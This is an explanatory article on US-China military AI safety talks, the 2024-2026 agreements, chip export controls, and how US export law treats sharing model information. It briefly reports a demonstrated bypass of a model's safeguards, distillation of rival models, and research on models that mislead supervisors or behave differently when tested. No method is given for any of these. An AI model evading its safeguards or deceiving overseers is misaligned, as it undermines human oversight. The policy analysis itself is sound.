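# Military talks on AI safety between states and developers under export controls

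## What is military engagement on AI safety, and why is it hard between rivals?

In military engagement on AI safety, armed forces, governments and AI companies share ways to keep artificial intelligence from failing dangerously or starting a fight that nobody ordered. This is much harder between rivals than between allies. The most important rivals today are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

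Suppose two rival navies both run uncrewed, AI-guided patrol boats in the same strait. Each navy wants the other's boats to hold a predictable course and stop safely when something breaks, but neither wants to help the other build a better warship. What can one navy usefully tell the other?

Parts of this case are real. In May 2026 the American boatbuilder Seasats (2026) announced that one of its uncrewed vessels had travelled the full length of the Taiwan Strait in five days, which the company called the first autonomous transit. During the trip, the vessel photographed Chinese warships that were not transmitting on the radio system ships use to identify themselves. Taiwan's coast guard is buying 25 uncrewed boats from another American firm, and the island's armed forces want another 1,320 that attack by ramming their targets, according to The Straits Times' *Sea drone makers compete in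 Taiwan for soaring investment*.

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report in the newspaper Dawn. Both boats were in the same navy's test, so nobody had to wonder whether the collision was an attack. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler raise the harder question of what happens when drone ships from two different countries collide. With no captain on board to radio an explanation, the other side has to guess from the boat's behaviour whether it was malfunctioning or following an order.

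AI can also cause trouble without controlling any equipment. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command fed a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then had AI write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air before anyone checked the report properly. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the episode from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, one of whom said it "almost started a war." The obvious remedy was to check the chatbot's work, which the US could do without China's help. Much of military AI safety can likewise be handled without a rival's cooperation. Talks with a rival matter for the remaining risks, mainly that two forces meet and misread each other.

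### Who talks to whom

Three pairings come up again and again, and they work differently.

One form of military engagement is between two militaries. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reported. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreements. Such contacts are easy to suspend. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it.

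Companies rather than armed forces build the most advanced AI, so military engagement on AI safety also involves developers and their own countries' militaries. They still fight about safety, even though they are supposedly on the same side. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a deadline to loosen the safeguards on its AI or lose a Pentagon contract, CNN (2026) reported. Anthropic later sued the Pentagon after the two reached an impasse over the use of its models for autonomous weapons.

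The remaining pairing, a developer and a rival state or its military, is the most awkward. In April 2026, at a meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give Beijing access to Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic refused. The request was unofficial and came up in a Track II dialogue, where experts talk without speaking for their governments, though they often advise them. It still alarmed White House officials, some of whom took it as a sign that Beijing would try every available route to the model, according to a New York Times story that La Nación ran as *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*.

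In practice the pairings overlap. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* that China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. If a developer is close to its country's military, a rival has reason to doubt anything that developer says about safety.

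| Pairing | What each side wants to learn | What each side fears to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival militaries | Which AI systems the other runs, who controls them, whom to call after an accident | Faults, the limits of sensors, what a vessel does when it loses contact |
| A developer and its own military | The military: where the model fails. The developer: what the military will use it for | The military: plans and classified data. The developer: trade secrets, and faults that might cost it the contract |
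| A developer and a rival state | The state: how strong the model is, and whether anyone will turn it against them. The developer: what hazards the rival's own laboratories have met | The developer: the model itself and how to build it. The state: the weak points in its own networks |

The entry about lost contact illustrates the difficulty. A navy that patrols the strait badly wants to know whether the other side's boat will stop, turn for home or carry on if its radio link fails. This is clearly a safety question, but an enemy who knew the answer would also know exactly what jamming the link would achieve.

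Talks between governments face the same difficulty. Former US officials told Chow that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That argument is sensible for an American audience, but a Chinese negotiator would see it as a reason to share as little as possible.

Not talking also carries risks. Militaries tend to assume the worst about each other, as noted in a 2020 commentary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A navy that knows nothing about a rival's boats will tend to treat a sudden swerve as hostile.

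### What they can exchange

Transparency here means telling the other side what systems and rules exist. A navy might say that it has uncrewed boats in the strait, that they are unarmed, and that an officer ashore must approve anything beyond patrolling, without explaining how the boats work. Governments already do some of this in public. The United States has published principles for the military use of AI, and 54 other countries support the 2023 international framework that reflects them.

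Accident prevention goes a step further, into how each side avoids failures and reports them. The two navies could agree on a passing distance, a signal that a boat has lost its link, and a telephone number. Another example is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026, which each government would use to tell the other about a serious AI accident or attack. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes such steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and stop short of arms control. They don't limit weapons, but are meant to lower the risk that one side misreads the other.

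Technical safety work is the exchange of methods, tests and tools. For example, engineers might compare ways to test, before a boat leaves port, whether its software mistakes a fishing net for open water. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The CSET commentary proposes that militaries start with common definitions and openness about policy, and share research only if those early steps go well.

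Engagement takes far more trust when the parties do the work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where each party pursues a common goal on its own, from collaboration, where they pursue it jointly. Two navies that each program the same passing distance into their boats are coordinating, while the American and British AI safety institutes, which have run joint tests of AI models, are collaborating.

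The kinds of exchange are easier to separate in theory than in actual talks. Suppose one navy promises that its boats will keep 500 metres away, and the other asks how it can be sure. An honest answer involves test results, which lead to questions about how the tests worked, and soon the engineers are discussing the collision-avoidance software that both sides had meant to leave out.

### Models, weights, access and tests

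What a party gives away depends a lot on which part of an AI system it shares. An AI model is a program that developers train rather than write line by line. During training, a computer works through huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does its task well. A small model might only steer a boat, while large general-purpose models such as Claude write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks by themselves.

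A model's weights are computer files, so copying them copies the model. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely.

Access through an API (application programming interface) gives away much less than sharing a model's weights. The customer sends requests and receives answers, but the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can keep records, refuse a request or close the account. With enough answers, though, a rival can train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. US officials worry that Chinese companies do this with American models.

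An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model could help hackers, for instance, testers can give it a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and breaks in. The testers could then share the score, the method or the test itself. On some subjects the test is the sensitive part, because it is hard to check whether a model can reveal a weapons secret without putting the secret in the answer key. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities involve information that bears on national security.

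### Why the law and deterrence both reward silence

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. They are meant to keep a rival, above all its armed forces, from buying or learning what would make it stronger. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules for items with both civilian and military uses. Bucknall and colleagues describe American controls on advanced chips as aiming to protect a national lead in AI by denying China the hardware it needs.

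Export controls can also apply to a finished model. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to limit Mythos, and a version of it with safeguards called Fable 5, to US citizens. The directive would have barred the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said one reason for the directive was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave another reason. He said the government had received a warning that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic would not fix the problem.

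If Sacks is right, a report of a safety fault helped bring about an export control. Other companies will have noticed. A developer may break the law by telling a foreigner too much, but no export rule requires it to disclose a hazard, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to keep quiet.

Deterrence also gives states a reason not to tell rivals how their systems fail. A deterrence posture is the mix of forces, deployments and declared intentions a state uses to convince a rival that an attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Taiwan's sea drones are part of its deterrence posture. Bryce Barros of the Global Taiwan Institute, a former US Senate adviser, says that they "complicate Chinese military operations and the calculus for it." This is partly because Chinese planners have to guess how many drones would get through. A frank list of the conditions in which the drones fail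 would help them make that estimate.

States want rivals to know about some of their strengths, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. In November 2026, for example, drone makers demonstrated their boats' speed and agility to Taiwanese officials at a marina, with the press present. Safety talks are harder because they are mostly about faults.

### The trade-off

Working with a rival on AI safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation. But it may also make the rival's AI more reliable, and a military can field reliable systems sooner and use them more effectively in a war. Better diplomacy can't remove this problem, which Imbrie and Kania describe in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for CSET.

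A Taiwanese project shows how closely safety and military capability are linked. Researchers there are developing software that lets fleets of aerial drones patrol the sea without a human directing each aircraft. They have programmed the drones to stay at least 100 feet apart and are adding the ability to dodge obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms*. These safety features are also much of what makes it possible to fly a fleet, and the fleet's purpose is to counter Chinese pressure around the island. Taipei would presumably not explain its obstacle avoidance to Beijing, even if doing so would reduce crashes for everyone.

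How much a rival gains from such help depends on how much its military cares about reliability before deploying a weapon, which Imbrie and Kania leave as an open question. Help with safety mostly means fewer collisions if a navy would launch half-tested boats anyway, but it brings the launch forward if the navy is holding the boats back until they work. The brief gives reasons to expect either, since military powers may rush out unsafe systems to gain an edge, but bureaucracy and the demands of testing may slow them down. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which aims to remove barriers to using AI, suggests that at least the American armed forces are in a hurry.

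The risk of an exchange depends as much on what is shared as on the rival's habits. Sharing a telephone number doesn't make anyone's boats more dangerous, and according to War on the Rocks, the dialogue and channel agreed in 2026 would not change the balance of AI power. Sharing working collision-avoidance code could make a rival's boats more dangerous. This harm is called capability leakage, which means that a rival gains usable capability or sensitive knowledge it would not have gained as soon without the exchange.

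## What have the United States and China agreed to discuss, and are chips part of the bargain?

The United States and China have put very little about AI in writing. They plan a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, and in 2024 they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this wording mentions chips. But the officials who lead the AI dialogue also negotiate trade, so the dialogue is hard to separate from American limits on selling chips to China.

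### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them. Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

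The American technical experts wanted to talk about the risks of AI, while the Chinese diplomats wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Afterward, the two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides did not hold a second round under Biden.

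Beijing probably chose its delegates to suit its aim. If it saw the export controls as the main problem, it made sense to send diplomats who handle relations with Washington, even though they can't say much about how to test a model. Sending Chinese engineers instead would have improved the conversation, but Beijing would still have made its demand about the controls.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement that year. At a November meeting in Lima, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House statement and an official Chinese summary included this point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Geneva talks are not thought to have covered the subject. It was much easier to agree on than export controls, because neither side had to give up a weapon or explain how any system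 worked.

### Two summits and two fact sheets

The next commitments came under President Trump, as part of a wider thaw. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, pointed out that the phrase was Xi's. It also found that the two governments gave different accounts of the commercial deals and of the next steps on rare earths, the minerals whose export China restricts. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) thought the new language would last only as long as the Trump administration stayed pragmatic.

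Reuters first reported plans for AI talks between the United States and China on 21 July. Four sources told the agency that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

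The talks took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters. Bessent called the day a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

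A cabinet secretary and a vice premier, who have the authority to make a deal, had replaced the specialists and department heads who met in Geneva. Both are economic officials, and nobody from either defence ministry leads the AI dialogue. The militaries meet separately.

The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship may have helped the two countries agree on an incident channel, but the embarrassment can't have started their dialogue on AI. CNN broke the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks, and Reuters had reported the planned talks two months earlier. The channel was on the list of agreed outcomes by 26 September. In 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, Wang Zhiyuan suggests that the error put AI on the agenda, but he concedes that neither government has connected the two.

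At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete. He wanted them to use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

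Each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which has eight points, the seventh on AI. The two texts use nearly the same wording for the dialogue and the channel, which suggests that officials negotiated it.

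The American and Chinese texts differ on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, in the American text, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but lists this separately from the AI dialogue.

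China's eight points do not mention export controls on chips. The American text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), mentions export controls only once, to note new Chinese controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl.

### November 2026

In a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to 央广网's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), a Chinese state radio report. Both sides still promised to continue the consultations.

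Four days later, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, but said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Besides the exchange of testing practices, he expected the governments to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

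On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new rules to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Trump and Xi met anyway, on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes two descriptions he gave of the agreement. He first said it covered "any military decisions that SI makes", and a little later that it meant no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover an AI deciding whether a patrol boat should ram a target, but the second might not.

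VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text that could settle the point. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. Xi had said much the same about human control in Washington in September, so the Chinese record shows no new commitment.

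| Subject | What the US put on record | What China put on record |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same point, in an official summary |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreement to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one "for AI incidents" |
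| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's remarks on television | A general statement that AI should stay under human control |

The Lima agreement is narrow, but both governments put it in writing, which makes it much easier to hold China to than the far broader Shenzhen agreement, known only from one man's interview. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), so the Shenzhen agreement could still be put in writing.

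Both fact sheets had promised that the dialogue would meet again in November. The two sides set the meeting for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. By early December, there was no public sign that it had taken place.

The AI session is so far unconfirmed. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since officials may have met privately, but China did publicise other meetings with Americans that month. Its Commerce Ministry announced the farm-trade talks of 23 and 24 November within a day, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported. Its navy announced talks on safety at sea on the day they ended, and its defence ministry confirmed the crisis-communication meeting of 2 and 3 November, which Global Times counts as that working group's fourth. The AI session may have been postponed, or the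 governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the promised exchange.

### Chips for safety?

At Geneva, China wanted the export controls lifted. The obvious bargain is to relax some chip controls in exchange for commitments on safety, and there is a decent case for it. The United States is asking China to talk candidly about how its AI fails while openly trying to slow that AI down. A concession on chips would be evidence that the United States wants safety and not just a permanent lead. It would also give China a reason to keep its commitments, because the United States could stop issuing licences if China broke them.

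If the United States trades chips for a safety commitment, it can't take them back once a Chinese company has them. But China could quietly drop a promise to test its models, and Washington might not find out for months. The same chips can also train models for the PLA, so the trade might strengthen the Chinese military.

So far nobody has made this trade. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to China, but no published text ties those sales to anything China does about safety. Bessent says Chinese customers have ordered few H200s because China is building up its own chip industry. If he is right, the United States could get little from China in return for the chips it is willing to sell, and would have to offer the chips it least wants to sell to get more.

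But Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and China's behaviour suggests that American hardware still matters to it. Its Commerce Ministry said that the 16 November rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures (The Business Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The published texts contain no promise about chips, so either Trump gave Xi a private assurance or the ministry is relying on the general language about "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which each side can interpret to suit its needs.

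On the eve of the September talks, Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times (2026) expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and argued that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Combined with Xi's remark about guarding against each other, this amounts to a case that controls undermine the dialogue. On this view, Washington is treating China as an adversary, which gives China little reason to share its safety problems. The United States would also lose its leverage over time as Chinese companies learn to do without American chips.

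The first half of that argument is strong, but the second half is hard to reconcile with Beijing's protests. If the curbs only strengthened Chinese industry, China would have no need to object. More plausibly, the controls hurt China now and help its chipmakers later, in which case both governments have a reason to bargain soon.

Another view is that chips should stay out of the talks altogether. Greer took this position before the September summit, saying that chip export controls were not on the agenda. Wang approves of the arrangement, comparing the incident channel to a system for handling car crashes that doesn't interfere with the race. Two countries can both want fewer accidents without agreeing on who should win, and they can settle a small dispute before resolving their largest one.

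The events of September are good evidence for this. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Chinese officials responded to the accusation but still came to New York 12 days later, where they agreed to a dialogue and a channel without getting anything on chips.

However, the AI and trade talks are less separate than they look. He Lifeng leads both for China, and he complained about trade restrictions on the 6 November call. Officials who deal with trade all week will still have it in mind when it is off the AI agenda. Including the AI talks in the trade mechanism gave them senior attention, but it also made them easy to use as leverage in trade disputes. A separate body of technical and military officials would be better protected, but its members might lack the rank to settle anything, as the officials in Geneva did.

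Some people argue that firm export controls make talks possible. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an ambitious version in which democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking their adversaries' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that accept their terms. Under his plan, rivals would eventually see that they did better by taking the deal than by competing. Anthropic would also gain from weaker Chinese competitors. Bessent's argument is less ambitious. He says that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the agreement on human involvement has nothing to do with competition.

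The record can't show that chip controls led China to negotiate, though the idea is reasonable, since a government that expects to win a race has little reason to discuss its rules. The United States had sweeping controls in place from October 2022, before all of these meetings. The Geneva meeting produced nothing, while those in Lima, Washington and Shenzhen each produced something. Because the controls were in place every time, they can't explain why the results differed. The record does show that controls don't make agreement impossible.

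Accounts differ on who needed the talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration asked for them out of fear that Beijing was pulling ahead, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Some people on each side therefore think the other agreed to talk out of weakness, and that belief may make it easier for both to attend.

Wang argues that the lead the controls are protecting has nearly gone. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the top American model scored 1,503 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. With that gap, the American model would win about 55% of the time. Voting on chatbot answers is a poor guide to skill at hacking or military planning, though, and Bessent puts China "many years behind" in chips. Both claims can be true, in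 which case controls have given the United States a large lead in hardware but a much smaller one in what people do with it, making the controls less useful for forcing a bargain.

The rules of 16 November were a natural test of whether talks can survive firm controls, since Washington tightened controls in the same week that it asked for an understanding on military AI. Xi went ahead with the meeting, and on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, despite its threat of countermeasures. This supports the view that talks can survive. The missing AI session might be evidence against that view if Beijing called it off over the chip rules, but there's no evidence of that so far.

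On balance, chips are not part of the bargain today. The agreements so far were possible without them because measures such as a phone line don't require China to give up anything it would want compensation for. If the governments get as far as exchanging their methods for testing advanced models, China will have more to give away and a better reason to ask for something in return, which will make Greer's rule harder to keep.

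### What Track II adds

Official talks stop easily, because attending them is a favour that a government can withdraw. Track II talks are harder to break off because the participants are mostly scholars, retired officers and former officials, so no government concedes anything when they meet. They can also try out an idea that a serving official couldn't mention without appearing to offer it, and if it goes badly, their governments can deny any involvement.

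The longest-running such dialogue on military AI began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, described the early rounds in the magazine *Noema* in 2020. The meetings continued through the diplomatic freeze of 2022 and the gap after Geneva. The two institutions have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, the kind of groundwork that Triolo expected the governments to start with in 2026.

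Talks on nuclear weapons followed a similar pattern. Official talks between the United States and China resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled, but semi-official exchanges continued. According to Asia Financial, Chinese academics used them to tell American scholars and retired officials that China's nuclear policy hadn't changed. The Americans couldn't confirm this, but the academics had some access to Beijing's thinking.

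It is much less clear whether any of this changes policy. There is good evidence that officials at least know about the meetings. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023, with the knowledge of the White House and Chinese officials. The official Geneva talks followed in 2024. The earlier meetings may have helped bring them about, but governments had plenty of other reasons to start talking about AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

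Experts had long urged the principle agreed at Lima, that humans keep control of nuclear launches, but American officials could have brought it there without help from unofficial (Track II) dialogue. In 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that Washington make this commitment and press China and Russia to match it, and the Pentagon's nuclear policy review adopted the principle in 2022. Track II may have helped to persuade the Chinese side, whose decisions are harder to trace, but nobody has produced a document or an official's testimony that shows it.

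At a Track II meeting in Singapore, Anthropic refused to share Mythos. The meeting left some White House officials more suspicious of Beijing, and it is the clearest case of a Track II meeting getting officials' attention.

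## When does sharing information about an AI model count as an export?

American law has not settled whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, a question Anthropic avoided when it refused to give Beijing access to Mythos. The law is much clearer about most of what people exchange in safety talks. A developer can discuss a published paper with anyone and can nearly always show a slide of test scores. The law is less clear about unpublished code, and the uncertainty grows as the other side gets more direct access to the model.

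Under American export control law, "export" covers more than sending something abroad. An engineer in a California office can export technology by explaining it to a colleague from another country. A wilful breach of the law carries up to 20 years in prison.

### From a conversation to an export

A lawyer applying the EAR asks what is being shared, whether it helps someone make or run a controlled product, whether anyone has released it, who receives it, and what the recipient will do with it. A "no" to an early question usually ends the inquiry.

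The EAR apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers all items in the United States and American items elsewhere. It leaves out information that doesn't fit the definition of technology. If an American officer tells a Chinese officer that the US Navy's patrol boats are unarmed, the EAR don't apply, although secrecy laws might. Most weapons come under the State Department's separate and stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

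The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or for related work such as repairing it. Technology can be conveyed in any form, including a conversation, a drawing or a look at a machine. But the word "necessary" excludes a lot of information. For example, a score of 71% on a hacking test helps a rival judge a model, but not build it.

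The Commerce Control List names the products that need a licence for at least some destinations. It controls technology only if that technology is "required" for a listed product, a rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. BIS gives the example of a product that is listed only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C can get the product to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E are "required", so the entry doesn't restrict A, B or C.

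Many safety methods resemble A, B and C. For example, a test of whether a boat's camera mistakes a fishing net for open water improves the boat, but it isn't what makes any listed product exceed its threshold.

Entries for military equipment, by contrast, often have no threshold. BIS explains that some military aircraft are on the list simply because their makers designed them for military use, so any technology peculiar to that purpose needs a licence, "regardless of significance". By the same reasoning, an entry for armed boats would cover advice on keeping other vessels out of the line of fire, but not collision-avoidance advice that suits any boat. Militaries therefore have less freedom than civilian laboratories to discuss the safety of their own systems.

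Software and technology that aren't on the list still fall under the EAR, in a leftover class called EAR99. They can go to most recipients without a licence.

An export happens when someone sends an item out of the country or releases technology or source code to a foreign person, whether in conversation, in writing or by letting the person see it. Sharing a password can also count if the sender knows it will give access to something that needs a licence. Owning technology is not in itself an export.

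A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A release to a Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen, for example, is an export to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. Deemed exports cover technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that a computer runs).

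Even an EAR99 item can need a licence, depending on who will receive it and how it will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items, and in January 2025 it added Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers. An exporter also needs a licence for anything it knows will go to Chinese military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by declining to ask. Separate rules restrict the personal help that Americans may give such bodies, even if no item changes hands.

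### What anyone may share

Technology and software are generally no longer subject to the EAR once their owner publishes them, which means making them available to the public with no limits on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. For example, an American laboratory might post a paper on how it checks whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Its staff can then go through the paper line by line with Chinese engineers. But if someone mentions an unpublished technique that made the test work, the paper's publication doesn't exempt it, and the laboratory's lawyer has to determine separately whether it is controlled technology.

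The EAR still covers a few items after they are published, such as files for printing a gun and some encryption software, but AI models are not among them. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that models with published weights have so far not been subject to export restrictions, because it is impossible to control the spread of a file that anyone may download.

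The publication rule is sensible for ordinary science, but it favours public disclosure even when a private warning would be safer. A developer may find a weakness that is too dangerous to publish but that a rival laboratory urgently needs to know about. The developer could need a licence to tell only that laboratory, but would not need one to publish the weakness.

Export controls allow some sharing of information about software flaws. The control list restricts technology for building intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences, but those entries exempt vulnerability disclosure. BIS defines this as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. If an American model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router, the developer can use this exemption to warn the company, but not to tell a Chinese spy agency, which is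 not responsible for fixing the router.

A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers work in progress. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field normally publish, provided the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Chinese and American academics who study why models mislead their supervisors can therefore share drafts and early results before publication.

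The exclusion covers the results of the research but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends the academics an unreleased model, their findings may not be subject to the EAR, but the model still is. The exclusion also stops applying to any result that the company decides to withhold. A sponsor may check a draft to make sure it doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's own secrets, but if the sponsor had a right to suppress the results, they would be subject to the EAR until that right lapsed.

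The rule for standards work is narrower. Engineers writing a standard may share unpublished technology or software that is classified EAR99 or is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, with some extra allowances for encryption and spacecraft. The standard must also be public, or the engineers must intend to make it public. American and Chinese engineers could use this rule to write an open standard for the signal an uncrewed boat gives when it loses its radio link. A confidential protocol between the two navies wouldn't qualify, even if it used the same signal.

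### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic received a directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specific exports, without publishing a rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world.

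Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher raised the warning about Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed it on to officials. Anthropic did not deny that the reported method of bypassing the safeguards worked in some cases. It replied that the method was narrow, that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

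Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones at short notice. The control on foreigners therefore also cut off Americans who used the models to defend computer networks.

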